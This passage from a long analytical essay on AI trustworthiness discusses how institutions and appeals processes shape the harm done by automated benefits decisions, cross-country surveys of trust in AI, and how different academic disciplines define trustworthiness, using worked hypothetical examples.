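Sometimes, though, an expectation helps create an obligation. On Hawley's account, people can take on commitments without stating them, and a company that encourages lonely customers to expect care from its chatbot has arguably taken one on. Customs can also help create obligations by settling what counts as respect. Amugongo and colleagues mention research ethics protocols in southern Africa that require researchers to get a community's consent before asking individuals for theirs. A company that collected medical data in a village there using only signed individual forms might meet every expectation in Norland and still wrong the villagers. It owes people respect in both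 places, but in the village respect includes asking the community first. The custom also makes practical sense, because data about some of the villagers can reveal a good deal about the rest.

The custom adds a condition without removing any others. If the community agrees but one woman refuses, the company may not use her data, because the protocol also requires her consent. A custom that let the chief's agreement override her refusal would be much harder to defend, no matter how many of her neighbours expected her to go along with it. A communal view of ethics does not require such a custom. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* bases its proposal on the community, but it also insists on the dignity of each person and calls for individuals to be able to withdraw their data from any model.

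## How do institutions affect whether an AI system deserves trust?

A right to withdraw one's data from a model is worth little unless some organisation has to honour the request. Most protections against AI systems likewise depend on an organisation to run checks, hear complaints or pay compensation. These organisations and their rules can affect what people believe about a system, as when a patient trusts a diagnostic program because a well-known hospital uses it. They can also affect what the system does to people. Staff can overrule it, appeals can reverse its decisions, courts can make its owner pay for harm, and engineers can repair its faults.

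An institution can change how trustworthy an AI system seems, how the system actually affects people, or both. A government logo may reassure people even if nobody in the government has tested the software, while a good inspector may protect people who have never heard of her.

### One benefits tool in two agencies

Suppose two regional agencies in Norland, one in the east and one in the west, pay housing benefit under the same national law to people with much the same culture. They buy the same program, which reads claimants' records and stops payments to anyone it classes as ineligible. Each agency has 8,000 entitled claimants, and the program wrongly stops payments to 5 per cent of them.

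The eastern agency's letter gives the reason for the decision, and a caseworker who can overrule the program hears any appeal within two weeks. Four in five of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and nine in ten of those appeals succeed. The western agency's letter gives no reason, appeals take more than a year, and the caseworker sees little except the program's decision. Only one in ten of the wrongly refused claimants there appeal, and half of those appeals succeed.

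| | Eastern agency | Western agency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused by the program | 400 | 400 |
| Appeal | 320 | 40 |
| Win their appeal | 288 | 20 |
| Never get the money | 112 (1.4%) | 380 (4.75%) |

In symbols, if the program wrongly refuses a share e of eligible claimants, a share a of them appeal, and a share w of those appeals succeed, the share who never get the money is:

e × (1 − a × w)

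An eligible claimant in the west is more than three times as likely to go unpaid as one in the east. If the eastern agency switched to a program that wrongly refused 15 per cent of eligible claimants, 4.2 per cent would go unpaid, still a smaller share than in the west. *The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that a system can be trustworthy for the person who receives its decisions even if its AI component is biased, because a human may compensate for the bias. A component that works perfectly doesn't guarantee a trustworthy system either.

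Appeals also help an agency find faults. If many of the eastern appeals come from people paid by the day, the agency can discover that the program misreads their wages and fix it. In the west, most of those people give up. The western agency might conclude from its 20 successful appeals that the program wrongly refuses one eligible claimant in 400, when the true figure is one in 20. It would have more reason to check if a court could make it compensate everyone it had wrongly refused.

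A program needs to be accurate even if it has a good appeals process. A family that wins its appeal after two weeks may already have missed the rent, and the 80 people in the east who didn't appeal may have been too ill to read the letter. Appeals also won't reveal mistakes in people's favour, because nobody appeals against those.

The program makes the same mistakes in both regions, but it needs to be much more accurate where its refusals are final in practice than where a caseworker can quickly reverse them. To match the east without changing its appeals process, the west would need a program that wrongly refused fewer than 1.5 per cent of eligible claimants. The example supports the standards claim. Institutions can also change performance itself, as slow hospital laboratories did with the sepsis alarm.

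### Relying on strangers

A claimant can't inspect the program and will probably never meet the people who run it. Sociologists have studied how people manage to rely on systems like this. *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, by Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, applies two classic sociological accounts to AI.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann saw trust as a way of coping with complexity. Nobody can find out everything that might go wrong, so at some point a person stops looking for information, accepts the risk and acts. Past experience gives her some grounds for this, but if she were certain, she wouldn't need trust. Luhmann distinguished trust in someone we know from trust in an organisation or an abstract institution, such as law, money or science. A shopkeeper who accepts a banknote from a stranger trusts money more than she trusts the stranger.

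Anthony Giddens, a British sociologist, pointed out that these two kinds of trust can affect each other because people act as representatives of systems. A patient may trust a doctor she has never met because she trusts medicine, or distrust a hospital but trust one physician who works there. Giddens called the places where people meet a system's representatives its "access points". Encounters there can build people's trust in the whole system, including the parts they don't see.

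A caseworker who listens to a claimant and corrects a mistake may make her more willing to trust the agency's software. Her trust is reasonable if the caseworker's conduct is typical of the agency. But a friendly caseworker with no power to correct mistakes could make the same impression, at least until the claimant needed one corrected.

### Trust in regulators and auditors

Knowles and Richards use these ideas to argue that public trust in AI depends more on regulators and auditors than on the systems themselves. Most research on trust in AI concerns a user who chooses a system, watches how it performs and adjusts her trust. But members of the public are often subject to AI systems they didn't choose and may not know about, and they lack the expertise to assess them. Their distrust puts little pressure on companies to improve, because they can't switch to a competitor.

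On this view, the public can only trust or distrust AI as a whole, which Knowles and Richards call "AI-as-an-institution". They mean the rules governing the organisations that make and use AI, and the resources for enforcing those rules, rather than the organisations themselves. Public trust in this institution depends on people seeing that it works. If companies break the rules and nobody punishes them, the rules lose their legitimacy. Regulators need enough power to act, but that power needs checks so that people don't have to rely on the goodwill of individual officials.

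Knowles and Richards propose that developers document their systems for outside auditors, who would gradually build up something like case law about which systems were trustworthy and why. They see no direct role for public explanations of how a model works, which might even reduce trust by suggesting that people must judge each system for themselves. People need to know instead that someone with the right skills has the resources to examine AI systems and the authority to enforce decisions about them.

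A benefits claimant doesn't need to know how the program works, but she does need to know why it refused her benefits. She can't easily appeal if, for example, she doesn't know that it counted her brother's wages as hers. Knowles and Richards want the public to be able to challenge AI systems, and they expect lawsuits to help develop the norms that auditors apply.

Under this argument, people still have to decide whether the regulator deserves trust. An auditor who has too little money, or who hopes for a job in the industry, could approve bad systems and give the public false confidence. Most people can't tell whether an auditor does her job well, just as they can't tell whether a program does. But a few regulators are easier to watch than thousands of programs, and journalists, courts and opposition parties can do much of the watching. How well this works depends on the country.

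### A survey of 47 countries

If Knowles and Richards are right, people with confidence in the institutions around AI should trust AI more. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG tested this in an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* reports a large gap between advanced and emerging economies.

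| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 52% | 69% |
| Think current laws and safeguards are adequate | 37% | 55% |
| Have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to use AI in the public interest | 64% | 84% |
| Have at least moderate confidence in their government to do so | 58% | 65% |

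Willingness to trust ranged from 25 per cent in Finland to 79 per cent in Nigeria. The researchers also used a single statistical model to compare four possible influences on trust. Belief in safeguards and confidence in institutions, counted as one influence, had the largest weight at 0.62, followed by the expected benefits of AI at 0.23, knowledge and training at 0.11, and worry about risks at −0.08. These results fit the view of Knowles and Richards that people's distrust has little to do with failing to understand how AI works.

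But the 0.62 probably exaggerates the influence of institutions. One of the questions about safeguards was whether there were enough of them to make respondents "feel comfortable with the use of AI". Saying yes to that is close to saying that you trust AI, so the answers were bound to agree with those about trust. People who already trust AI for other reasons may also assume that someone is supervising it.

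The survey measured beliefs about safeguards, which can differ greatly from the safeguards themselves. While 43 per cent of respondents thought that current laws and safeguards were adequate, 83 per cent didn't know of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. At least a quarter must therefore have thought the safeguards adequate without knowing of any such measure. In Germany, the share who thought regulation adequate fell from 41 per cent in 2022 to 31 per cent in 2024, although the European Union had adopted its AI Act in the meantime. The decline may have been reasonable, because AI had changed a lot in those two years and most of the Act's rules had not yet taken effect.

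One KPMG survey result fits less well with the emphasis on outside auditors. Asked what would make them more willing to trust an AI system, 74 per cent of people chose assurance by an independent third party, the lowest share for any option. Laws on responsible use and human power to override the system were each chosen by 84 per cent, and clear accountability when something goes wrong by 82 per cent.

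### Is the gap about AI?

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, who ran the survey, suggest in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) that people in emerging economies trust AI more because they have more to gain from it. But some of the gap may have little to do with AI. The communications firm Edelman (2026) measures average trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. Its 2026 index is 66 for developing countries and 49 for developed ones, and scores range from 80 in China and the United Arab Emirates to 38 in Japan. The 17-point gap between developing and developed countries is close to the 18-point gap in willingness to trust AI. The two surveys group countries differently, so this similarity may be a coincidence. Still, people who trust most institutions would tend to trust the AI systems those institutions use.

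Trust in AI regulation also varies widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that an average of 54 per cent of people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, with 81 per cent in Singapore and 31 per cent in the United States. In a separate survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, finds that attitudes to AI have changed little since a sudden shift after the release of ChatGPT.

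Online surveys may overstate the gap. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerians in the Melbourne survey were more urban and better educated than the general population. Indian respondents to that survey were among those who claimed to know most about AI, yet Pew Research Center found that only 14 per cent of Indians had heard a lot about it, compared with around half of people in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. The gap remained when Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education, but Indians who join online panels may differ from other Indians in further ways.

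### Democracy and perceived trustworthiness

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, combined the Melbourne survey's national averages with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10 on such things as elections, civil liberties and how well the government functions. For perceived trustworthiness they used nine questions, including whether AI systems are accurate and safe to use, with answers from 1 to 7. More democratic countries had lower averages. The line that best fits the 47 countries is:

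perceived trustworthiness = 5.935 − 0.173 × democracy score

The unadjusted model predicts an average of about 5.4 for a country that scores 3 on democracy and about 4.4 for one that scores 9. When Kiss and Rosa-García adjusted for sex, age, education, national income and AI literacy, the democracy coefficient shrank from −0.173 to −0.068, which reduces the predicted difference between those two countries from about 1.0 to 0.4. The adjusted result is still statistically significant. For trust itself, meaning willingness to rely on AI systems and share information with them, the coefficient shrank from −0.179 to −0.044, which is not significant.

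Differences in democracy are also associated with part of the gap in attitudes to AI between emerging and advanced economies. Kiss and Rosa-García say that controlling for democracy scores reduces the gap by 35 to 40 per cent, but their coefficients imply reductions of 35 per cent for acceptance of AI, 42 per cent for perceived trustworthiness and 45 per cent for trust.

The pattern also appears with two other democracy indices, with democracy scores from 2017, and after excluding China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, which combine low democracy scores with high trust in AI. For perceived trustworthiness, it remains after adjusting for how individualist each country is, so cultural individualism doesn't seem to explain all of it.

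Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with unexplained official decisions may get used to them, defer to authority, or come to defend their institutions. But respondents in an authoritarian country might also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes, and a free press might report more of AI's failures. National averages are compatible with all of these explanations, and with democracy having no effect.

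Democracies differ from other countries in many ways, and 47 countries are too few to separate the effects of those differences. The full model has 11 predictors, or about four countries for each. Neighbouring countries also tend to have similar histories and economies, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated countries would.

Adjusting for more variables can even make the estimate less accurate. If an authoritarian government runs a large AI training programme that leads participants to trust AI, adjusting for AI literacy would remove part of the government's effect on trust. The 2017 scores help address the concern that AI has recently damaged democracy, rather than democracy affecting attitudes to AI, but they can't rule out earlier causes of both democracy levels and attitudes to AI.

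National averages don't show what individuals think, either. Even if more democratic countries had lower average trust in AI, the strongest supporters of democracy in each country could still trust it more than their compatriots do. Kiss and Rosa-García describe their results as correlations. They also cite Pham and colleagues' study of 4,004 people in eight European countries, which found more positive attitudes to AI in flawed democracies than in full ones, but no difference in trust in "AI solutions".

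### Why high trust is not evidence of trustworthiness

Nothing in the surveys suggests that people trust AI more where it serves them better, so a country's high trust in AI can't be taken as evidence that its AI systems deserve trust. Nigerians were three times as willing to trust AI as Finns, but people in many countries use the same popular chatbots, so differences between products can hardly explain the gap.

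A country's average trust in AI isn't informative about whether its AI systems deserve trust. Better institutions could in principle explain higher trust in some countries, since the eastern and western agencies show that the same software can serve people much better in one place than in another. But protection would then have to be better where trust is higher, and the democracy results, if anything, point the other way, because people who have civil liberties can usually challenge an official decision more easily. These results don't prove that high trust goes with poor protection, since the Democracy Index doesn't measure appeals against AI systems and an undemocratic country could have an excellent benefits agency. Nor do they suggest that Finnish AI must be good because Finns distrust it.

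People's trust in an institution can be better evidence when they have seen how it behaves. If, among claimants who have appealed, those in the east trust their agency more than those in the west trust theirs, the agencies' conduct is a likely reason. Even so, an agency that wants to know whether its program deserves trust would learn more by checking a random sample of refusals and counting the mistakes it failed to correct.

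### When distrust is warranted

Better communication might only mislead people in the west of Norland, though governments and companies often treat public distrust of AI as an obstacle that it could remove. If the program reviews an eligible claimant there every year and makes its mistakes at random, she has about a one in five chance of losing money for good at least once in five years, compared with about one in fifteen in the east. If the program keeps misreading irregular wages, someone paid by the day runs a much higher risk than these averages suggest, so she has good reason to distrust the software even if she doesn't understand it.

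*Humble Machines* (2022) attributes much of the public's distrust of AI to the fear that it will wrongly treat honest people as untrustworthy. It calls this distrust warranted because such mistakes happen and can have serious consequences. It recommends that those in power practise "humble trust", which includes questioning their own suspicions and caring about the harm they do to honest people as well as about catching dishonest ones. For example, a benefits agency could count the eligible claimants it refuses as carefully as the fraud it prevents.

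People whom institutions have failed may also know things that other people don't. In the Melbourne survey, 69 per cent of people with high incomes thought AI regulation was sufficient, but only 28 per cent of people with low incomes did. The doubts of people with low incomes could reflect their having had much less training in AI, but they are also more likely to depend on agencies like the western one, and some may have learned from experience how hard it is to reverse a wrong decision.

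Warranted distrust can be wrong about a particular system, like the Sudlanders' distrust after their newspaper scandal, and the mistake can be harmful. A woman whom the benefits agency has treated badly might refuse to let a hospital use a program that would have found her cancer. Her experience is some evidence about how public bodies in her region treat people like her, but weak evidence about the hospital's program.

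Distrust can also outlast the failures that caused it. Suppose the western agency hires better caseworkers, and nine in ten appeals now succeed, as in the east. If claimants still expect to lose and only one in ten appeals, the share of eligible people who never get their money falls only from 4.75 to 4.55 per cent. The agency could tell them that appeals now work, but after years of bad treatment they would have good reason to wait for proof. It would do better to have a caseworker check every refusal before payments stop. If she caught nine in ten of the program's mistakes, only 0.5 per cent of eligible claimants would lose their money, even if nobody appealed.

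## Do academic disciplines mean the same thing by trustworthiness?

The managers of a benefits agency who want to check whether their program is trustworthy have to decide whom to ask. If disciplines mean different things by "trustworthy", a statistician, a lawyer and a psychologist could disagree about whether the program is trustworthy without any of them being wrong.

### One CV-screening tool, five assessments

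Suppose a pharmacy chain in Norland buys a program that reads CVs and decides which applicants get an interview. The job requires a certificate that colleges introduced only ten years ago, so older applicants are less likely to have it. To test the program, experienced recruiters read 1,000 CVs and judged which applicants were qualified.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
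| Qualified, according to the recruiters | 200 | 120 |
| Qualified and shortlisted by the program | 180 | 108 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted by the program | 15 | 19 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 39% | 25% |

Five experts receive these figures, along with the contract, Norland's employment law and some interviews and questionnaires.

The computer scientist looks for properties she can measure. As Tropmann-Frick and colleagues explain, her field breaks trust down into qualities such as fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability, and gives each a metric. To measure robustness, for example, researchers attack a model and count how often the attacks succeed. The CV program classifies 93 per cent of applicants correctly. In both age groups it shortlists 90 per cent of the qualified applicants and 5 per cent of the unqualified ones. These equal error rates meet a common definition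 of fairness, and she reports that the program is trustworthy.

The lawyer starts from the employer's duties. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) observe in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that under the EU's AI Act, trustworthiness depends on whether a system's risks are acceptable. The word appears in only two of the Act's articles, one on its purpose and one on voluntary codes of conduct, so lawyers have to look at more specific rules. In Norland, an employer that shortlists one age group at less than four fifths of the rate for another must show that the job needs the requirement that causes the gap. The chain shortlists older applicants at about 65 per cent of the rate for younger ones, and it has never examined whether its assistants need the certificate. The lawyer therefore reports that the program isn't trustworthy. The computer scientist's test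 missed the problem because the gap comes from the job requirement, not from the program's mistakes.

The psychologist studies how people judge the program. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) summarises her field's best-known model, which comes from a 1995 paper by Roger Mayer and colleagues. The model defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions because you expect them to do something important, whether or not you can monitor them. In this model, people trust someone more if they see ability, benevolence (goodwill towards them) and integrity (keeping to principles they accept). The evidence usually comes from a questionnaire. The chain's recruiters give the program high marks for ability, while rejected applicants give it low marks for benevolence and integrity, so the psychologist reports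 that the recruiters find it trustworthy and the applicants don't.

She might also use Lee and See's 2004 model of trust in automation. The model describes how closely people's trust matches what a system can do (calibration), how much their trust changes when the system's abilities change (resolution), and how much it depends on the particular system and situation (specificity). If the recruiters trust the program just as much to choose warehouse managers, which nobody has tested it for, their trust has low specificity.

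The sociologist asks whether applicants are trusting the chain, the program's makers, the program itself, its training data or one particular decision. She found in interviews that applicants accept the program because they know the chain as a decent employer. This is trust in an institution, in Luhmann's sense. But the chain has not checked the program since buying it, so its reputation is weak evidence of how the program treats people. She reports that the chain has not earned the applicants' trust in this case.

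The philosopher asks who can answer for a rejection. In the philosophical part of their paper, Tropmann-Frick and colleagues connect trust with answerability, because we expect someone we trust to be able to justify their conduct when questioned. Only the people behind a program can do this, but the contract lets both the chain and the vendor refuse to discuss individual rejections. The philosopher reports that the program is reliable and the two companies are untrustworthy.

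These experts are simplified examples, because people within one field disagree too. Another computer scientist might compare shortlisting rates instead of error rates and find the same age gap as the lawyer. The philosophers Simion and Kelp would be willing to call the program itself trustworthy. A verdict depends on which measure or theory an assessor chooses, and her discipline only makes some choices more likely.

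### The words that governments and researchers use

Policy documents and research papers show a similar division of interests. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) compared ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States with 322,209 AI research papers from 2010 to 2021 that used at least one of a set of words connected with trustworthy AI in their title or abstract. Six ideas appeared consistently in the policy documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Accountability was one of the most common terms in policy but the rarest in research. In 2021 it appeared in 276 papers, while some form of "reliability" appeared in 14,812.

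The ratio of more than fifty to one exaggerates the difference, because "reliable" is an ordinary word that researchers apply to many things besides AI. Toney-Wails and colleagues read the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term. About a third of those that mentioned reliability were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. But even if only half of the 14,812 papers that mentioned reliability were about the reliability of AI, there would be about 27 for every paper that mentioned accountability.

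Some words also had different meanings. A minister who promises to remove bias from AI means unfair treatment of people, but nearly two thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a technical sense, such as the built-in assumptions without which a model couldn't learn from examples. Policy documents use "security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack, while most of the papers were about using AI to protect other things, and a few used the word only in passing, as in "food security". Even specialists disagree about "explainability" and "interpretability", which Amazon defines in nearly the opposite way to NIST, the American standards agency.

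Governments also differ from one another on what fairness means. The Australian, Japanese, British and American documents connect it with avoiding discrimination. Canada's draw on procedural fairness, a principle of its administrative law. It entitles people who apply to the government to an impartial decision without undue delay, a chance to be heard and reasons for the outcome. A public employer in Canada that used the pharmacy chain's program might treat every age group alike and still be unfair in this sense, because it gave no reasons.

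Toney-Wails and colleagues conclude that these differences do not amount to substantial disagreement about the principles. This seems right, as far as their evidence goes, because word counts show what people write about, and people can write about different things without disagreeing. An engineer who describes a tumour detector as reliable isn't denying that somebody should be accountable for it. The papers predate ChatGPT, so researchers may now divide their attention differently.

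### What two AI ethics conferences study

Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues looked more closely at a smaller group of researchers in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. They reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two AI ethics conferences that bring together computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and philosophers. They found 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness", and analysed 43 after removing extended abstracts, literature reviews and papers that used the word but contributed little to the subject.

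They sorted the ways these papers understood trustworthiness into seven themes:

- transparency
- benchmarks, audits and compliance with rules
- people's tendency to see AI as human
- ethical considerations such as fairness
- effects on society, including regulation and accountability for harm
- technical robustness and justified reliance on it
- definitions taken from psychology or from standards bodies

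Transparency was also the most common of the qualities listed in an international standard on trustworthiness. It appeared in 21 of the 43 papers, while safety and reliability appeared in three each. In the much larger collection that Toney-Wails and colleagues studied, reliability and safety were among the most common terms and transparency was among the rarest. The two teams counted differently, so the comparison is rough, but the ethics conferences seem to share more vocabulary with governments than with AI research in general.

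Mehrotra and colleagues' review deliberately excluded papers that discuss what trustworthiness is without offering a way to measure or otherwise apply it. That probably left out a good deal of philosophy, so the review's seven themes are a better guide to what researchers measure than to everything they think trustworthiness means.

### Measuring trust instead of trustworthiness

The review's most serious criticism is that the field confuses measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Some of the 43 papers tested systems, for example by calculating how many of a model's positive results were correct. Others gave people questionnaires or counted how often their answers agreed with the AI's. Both kinds of result can be called trustworthiness, but only tests of the system measure how well it works.

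Suppose the pharmacy chain's recruiters accept the program's recommendation for 85 per cent of CVs. The vendor then gives the program a more polished screen, with a green tick beside each recommended applicant, and acceptance rises to 95 per cent. The program still classifies 93 per cent of applicants correctly. The vendor would be making the mistake that Mehrotra and colleagues describe if it announced that its product had become more trustworthy. The change might even do harm, because recruiters would catch fewer of the program's errors.

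Mehrotra and colleagues also looked for verification (objective evidence that a system has the qualities in question) and validation (similar evidence from real conditions of use). They found no explicit attempt at either in 34 of the 43 papers. Five of the other nine relied on surveys, which can confirm only that people find a system trustworthy. By counting surveys as verification, Mehrotra and colleagues partly repeat the confusion they criticize, and fewer than nine papers may have evidence about how systems actually behave.

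The charge applies to studies that use questionnaires only when they draw conclusions about the system from people's opinions of it. Research on trust has to measure trust, and 24 of the 43 papers gave trust as a reason for their work. One of the papers, by Schoeffer and colleagues, aimed to help people judge whether automated decisions were fair, and tested how well explanations did this in a controlled experiment. Mehrotra and colleagues object that what the participants found adequate may differ from what people who have actually been refused a loan would need. Even if the experiment is a good study of explanations and perceptions, it could not establish that the refusals were fair.

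Baltes and colleagues find a more extreme version of the problem in research on AI assistants that write code. Some studies, several of them with co-authors from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, treat programmers as trusting an assistant if they accept its suggestions. But a programmer with a deadline might accept code she doubts, and many programmers say they distrust the accuracy of the assistants they use. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of trust. It is an even worse measure of whether an assistant deserves trust, since people also accept code with security holes.

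Neighbouring fields differ widely in how often their papers build on an established model of trust. In information systems, the study of how organisations use computers, 20 of 24 papers on trust did so. In software engineering, only one of 13 papers cited the definition by Mayer and colleagues and used a related model. Baltes and colleagues drew these small samples from the top results of a search engine, but the contrast is large. It suggests that "computer science" is too broad a category to have a single view of trust.

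### A redefinition from weather research

Some researchers deliberately include perception in the definition of trustworthiness. In *(Re)Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on trust between people, trust in automation, and trust and risk. They propose that trustworthiness in practice is perceptual, because users judge for themselves whether to trust a model's output, even if its developers have followed every standard. They also call it context-dependent, because a user's judgement can vary with factors like time pressure and how much is at stake. Several of the researchers study weather and climate, and a summary by a group at Colorado State University mentions meteorology as one application, but the proposal is based on the literature review, not on an experiment with forecasters.

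NCAR, an American centre for atmospheric research, says on its website that trustworthiness is a judgement by the people who use an AI, "not a property of the AI itself".

Read literally, this merges trustworthiness with perceived trustworthiness. Perceived trustworthiness differs from trust, since a forecaster can judge that a model deserves her trust and still be too nervous to rely on it. But merging trustworthiness with either one has the same unwelcome result that she could never be wrong about whether a model is trustworthy. Suppose a forecaster judges a hail prediction model trustworthy because she likes its clear maps, and it then misses half of the season's hailstorms. We would normally say that she thought the model was trustworthy and found out that it wasn't. If trustworthiness were her judgement, the model would have become untrustworthy only when she changed her mind, even though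 it had been missing storms at the same rate all spring.

The definition is also hard to state without relying on the distinction it removes. Wirz and colleagues write of a user's "perceived trustworthiness", which would mean a perception of a perception if trustworthiness were already a perception. A forecaster who asks whether the hail model is trustworthy wants to know whether hail will fall where the model predicts it, not what she thinks of the model.

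A more charitable reading, suggested by the phrase "in practice", is that Wirz and colleagues mainly want to warn developers that meeting a standard won't by itself make forecasters use a model. That warning is true and useful, but it is only the perception claim, which doesn't require a new definition of trustworthiness.

Their example of time pressure may support a stronger claim than they make. A forecaster with five minutes to issue a warning needs a model whose output she can read at a glance, while a colleague planning for next week can study twenty maps. A slow, complicated model could therefore deserve the colleague's reliance but not hers, because their jobs require different things. This is an example of the standards claim, and it would hold even if both forecasters were mistaken about the model.

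### A loose concept or a common framework?

Tropmann-Frick and colleagues prefer to accept any differences in what the fields mean by trust rather than try to remove them. They propose treating trust as a boundary concept, a term that the historian of science Ilana Löwy used in a 1992 study of immunology. Such a concept is loose enough for several fields to use together, although each defines it in its own way. For example, computer scientists and lawyers could design a test together without first agreeing on what trust is. The paper covers computer science, sociology, philosophy and law, and suggests adding psychology and economics later.

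Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, make a related proposal based on discussions among the heads of interdisciplinary institutes at George Washington University. In their view, the lack of an agreed definition of trustworthy AI comes from four different worldviews, each with its own idea of what counts as knowledge, rather than from a technical gap that more work could fill. If they are right, a shared glossary would not end the disagreement.

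A loose concept helps people start working together. The pharmacy chain could invite all five experts to discuss "trust in the CV program", and each would probably bring up something the others had missed. But the looseness becomes a problem in their report, because if they wrote only that the program was "trustworthy", a manager would not know whether they had checked the error rates, the age gap or the contract.

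The proposal also risks obscuring the distinction between trust and trustworthiness, because computer scientists' metrics describe a system, while psychologists' questionnaires record people's attitudes toward it. Baltes and colleagues point out that philosophers and psychologists both draw this distinction, so other disciplines can't dismiss it as one field's concern.

Krueger, Riedl and colleagues argue for a common framework in *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era* (2025). They analysed 34,459 articles about trust and found that in 98.7 per cent of them every author worked at an academic or research institution. Only 0.8 per cent had authors from both academia and groups such as companies or public bodies. These figures suggest that few outsiders help to decide what the research is about, though researchers may have consulted people who weren't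 listed as authors.

In their framework, researchers and outsiders consider five elements of each problem together: the quality that makes a system trustworthy, the risk, the user, the relationships affected and the field of use. They apply it to discrimination in hiring, where the quality is fairness, the risk is bias in a language model, the user is a job applicant, the people affected belong to a racial minority, and the field is recruitment. For the pharmacy chain, this would be a good way to make sure the computer scientist heard about the applicants, but it wouldn't help her decide how to weigh an accurate shortlist against an unexplained rejection.

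The framework's terms can also change meaning when researchers apply them to AI. Krueger and colleagues, who include Roger Mayer, adapt the three factors from psychology. Ability becomes technical performance, benevolence becomes qualities such as privacy and fairness, and integrity becomes qualities such as explainability and accountability. They acknowledge that benevolence and integrity are not intrinsic to an AI system but come from its design and from regulation. But in the original model, benevolence was goodwill towards the person who trusts. If a vendor protected applicants' data only because it feared a fine, its program would count as benevolent in the new sense even though nobody involved had any goodwill.

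Krueger and colleagues also tend to treat low trust as a problem to solve. Their longest example is Cruise, a robotaxi company that lost its permit in California in 2023 after a car trapped an injured woman beneath it. They describe how experts and the public could work together on strategies to increase trust in self-driving cars. Several of the concerns they list, such as safety and accountability, are about whether the cars deserve trust. Raising trust without fixing those problems would lead more people to ride in unsafe cars, while fixing them would be a success even if nervous passengers took years to notice.

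### Does the system change with the assessor?

So there is good evidence for at least a modest form of the meaning claim. Researchers and officials use some of the same words in different senses, and research on trustworthiness sometimes measures people's opinions instead. But neither of the two most likely explanations of this disagreement implies that a system's trustworthiness depends on the discipline of whoever assesses it.

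The fields may be studying different parts of one thing. A roofer may find nothing wrong with a house in which an electrician finds dangerous wiring. The house has a good roof and bad wiring, and it is unsafe for anyone who sleeps there, whatever their trade. Similarly, if a trustworthy CV program has to be accurate, lawful and open to challenge, the pharmacy chain's program meets one of these requirements and fails two. The computer scientist's figures are correct, but she should have reported that the program was accurate, with equal error rates, and not that it was trustworthy.

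Or the fields may be using "trustworthiness" to mean different things. A cook and a customer can both be right about the same curry if the cook calls it hot because it has just left the stove and the customer says it isn't hot because it contains no chilli.

In the pharmacy case, accuracy, lawful treatment and a person who can answer for decisions are all plausible parts of what the chain owes applicants when it uses its program. The psychologist's ratings instead record perceived trustworthiness. The sociologist studies both why people trust the chain and whether it has done anything to deserve that trust.

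To find out whether the experts really disagree, we can replace "trustworthy" with what each of them checked. The computer scientist can accept that older applicants are shortlisted at 65 per cent of the younger rate, and the lawyer can accept that the program is right about 93 per cent of applicants. Neither has any reason to dispute the questionnaires or the wording of the contract. They may still disagree about whether the chain should keep using the program, but that disagreement is about what the chain owes older applicants. If the computer scientist thinks the age gap doesn't matter and the lawyer thinks it does, coming from different disciplines doesn't make them both right.

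On Simion and Kelp's theory, engineers and lawyers could both be right here, like the auditors and the lawyer who assessed the credit model. Even then, the program treats a 55-year-old applicant the same way whichever group is talking about it.

Mehrotra and colleagues might object that this underrates the influence of definitions, since they conclude that trustworthiness is a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it". Definitions do matter a great deal in practice. If the vendor can decide that "trustworthy" means accurate, nobody will look at the age gap or the contract, and some older applicants will lose a fair chance of a job because the definition hid the problem. But a definition can't make the program trustworthy, because rewording the vendor's brochure wouldn't change how the program treats those applicants.

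An assessor can still make a difference by prompting other people to act. After reading the lawyer's report, the chain might discover that its assistants don't need the certificate and stop asking for it. The program would then shortlist more older applicants and deserve their trust more. The chain might never have made the change if it had hired only the computer scientist. But the improvement would come from the new job requirements, and the computer scientist could confirm it from the new shortlists as easily as the lawyer could.

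## Can surveys compare trust in AI between countries?

*Beyond the machine* reports a November 2024 survey that asked people in Japan and the United Kingdom how much they trusted AI, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The average was 3.41 in Japan (2,195 people) and 2.48 in the United Kingdom (1,040 people). A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it shows greater trust in Japan only if people with the same level of trust would choose the same number in both countries. They might not, because people in one country may avoid the ends of any scale, or the Japanese word for "completely" may be weaker than the English one.

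A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its scores mean the same thing in every group that researchers compare. Every ranking of countries by trust depends on this property, including the one from the 47-country survey, in which Nigerians were three times as willing to trust AI as Finns.

### Why a higher score need not mean more trust

Psychologists usually model an answer like this:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying trust + error

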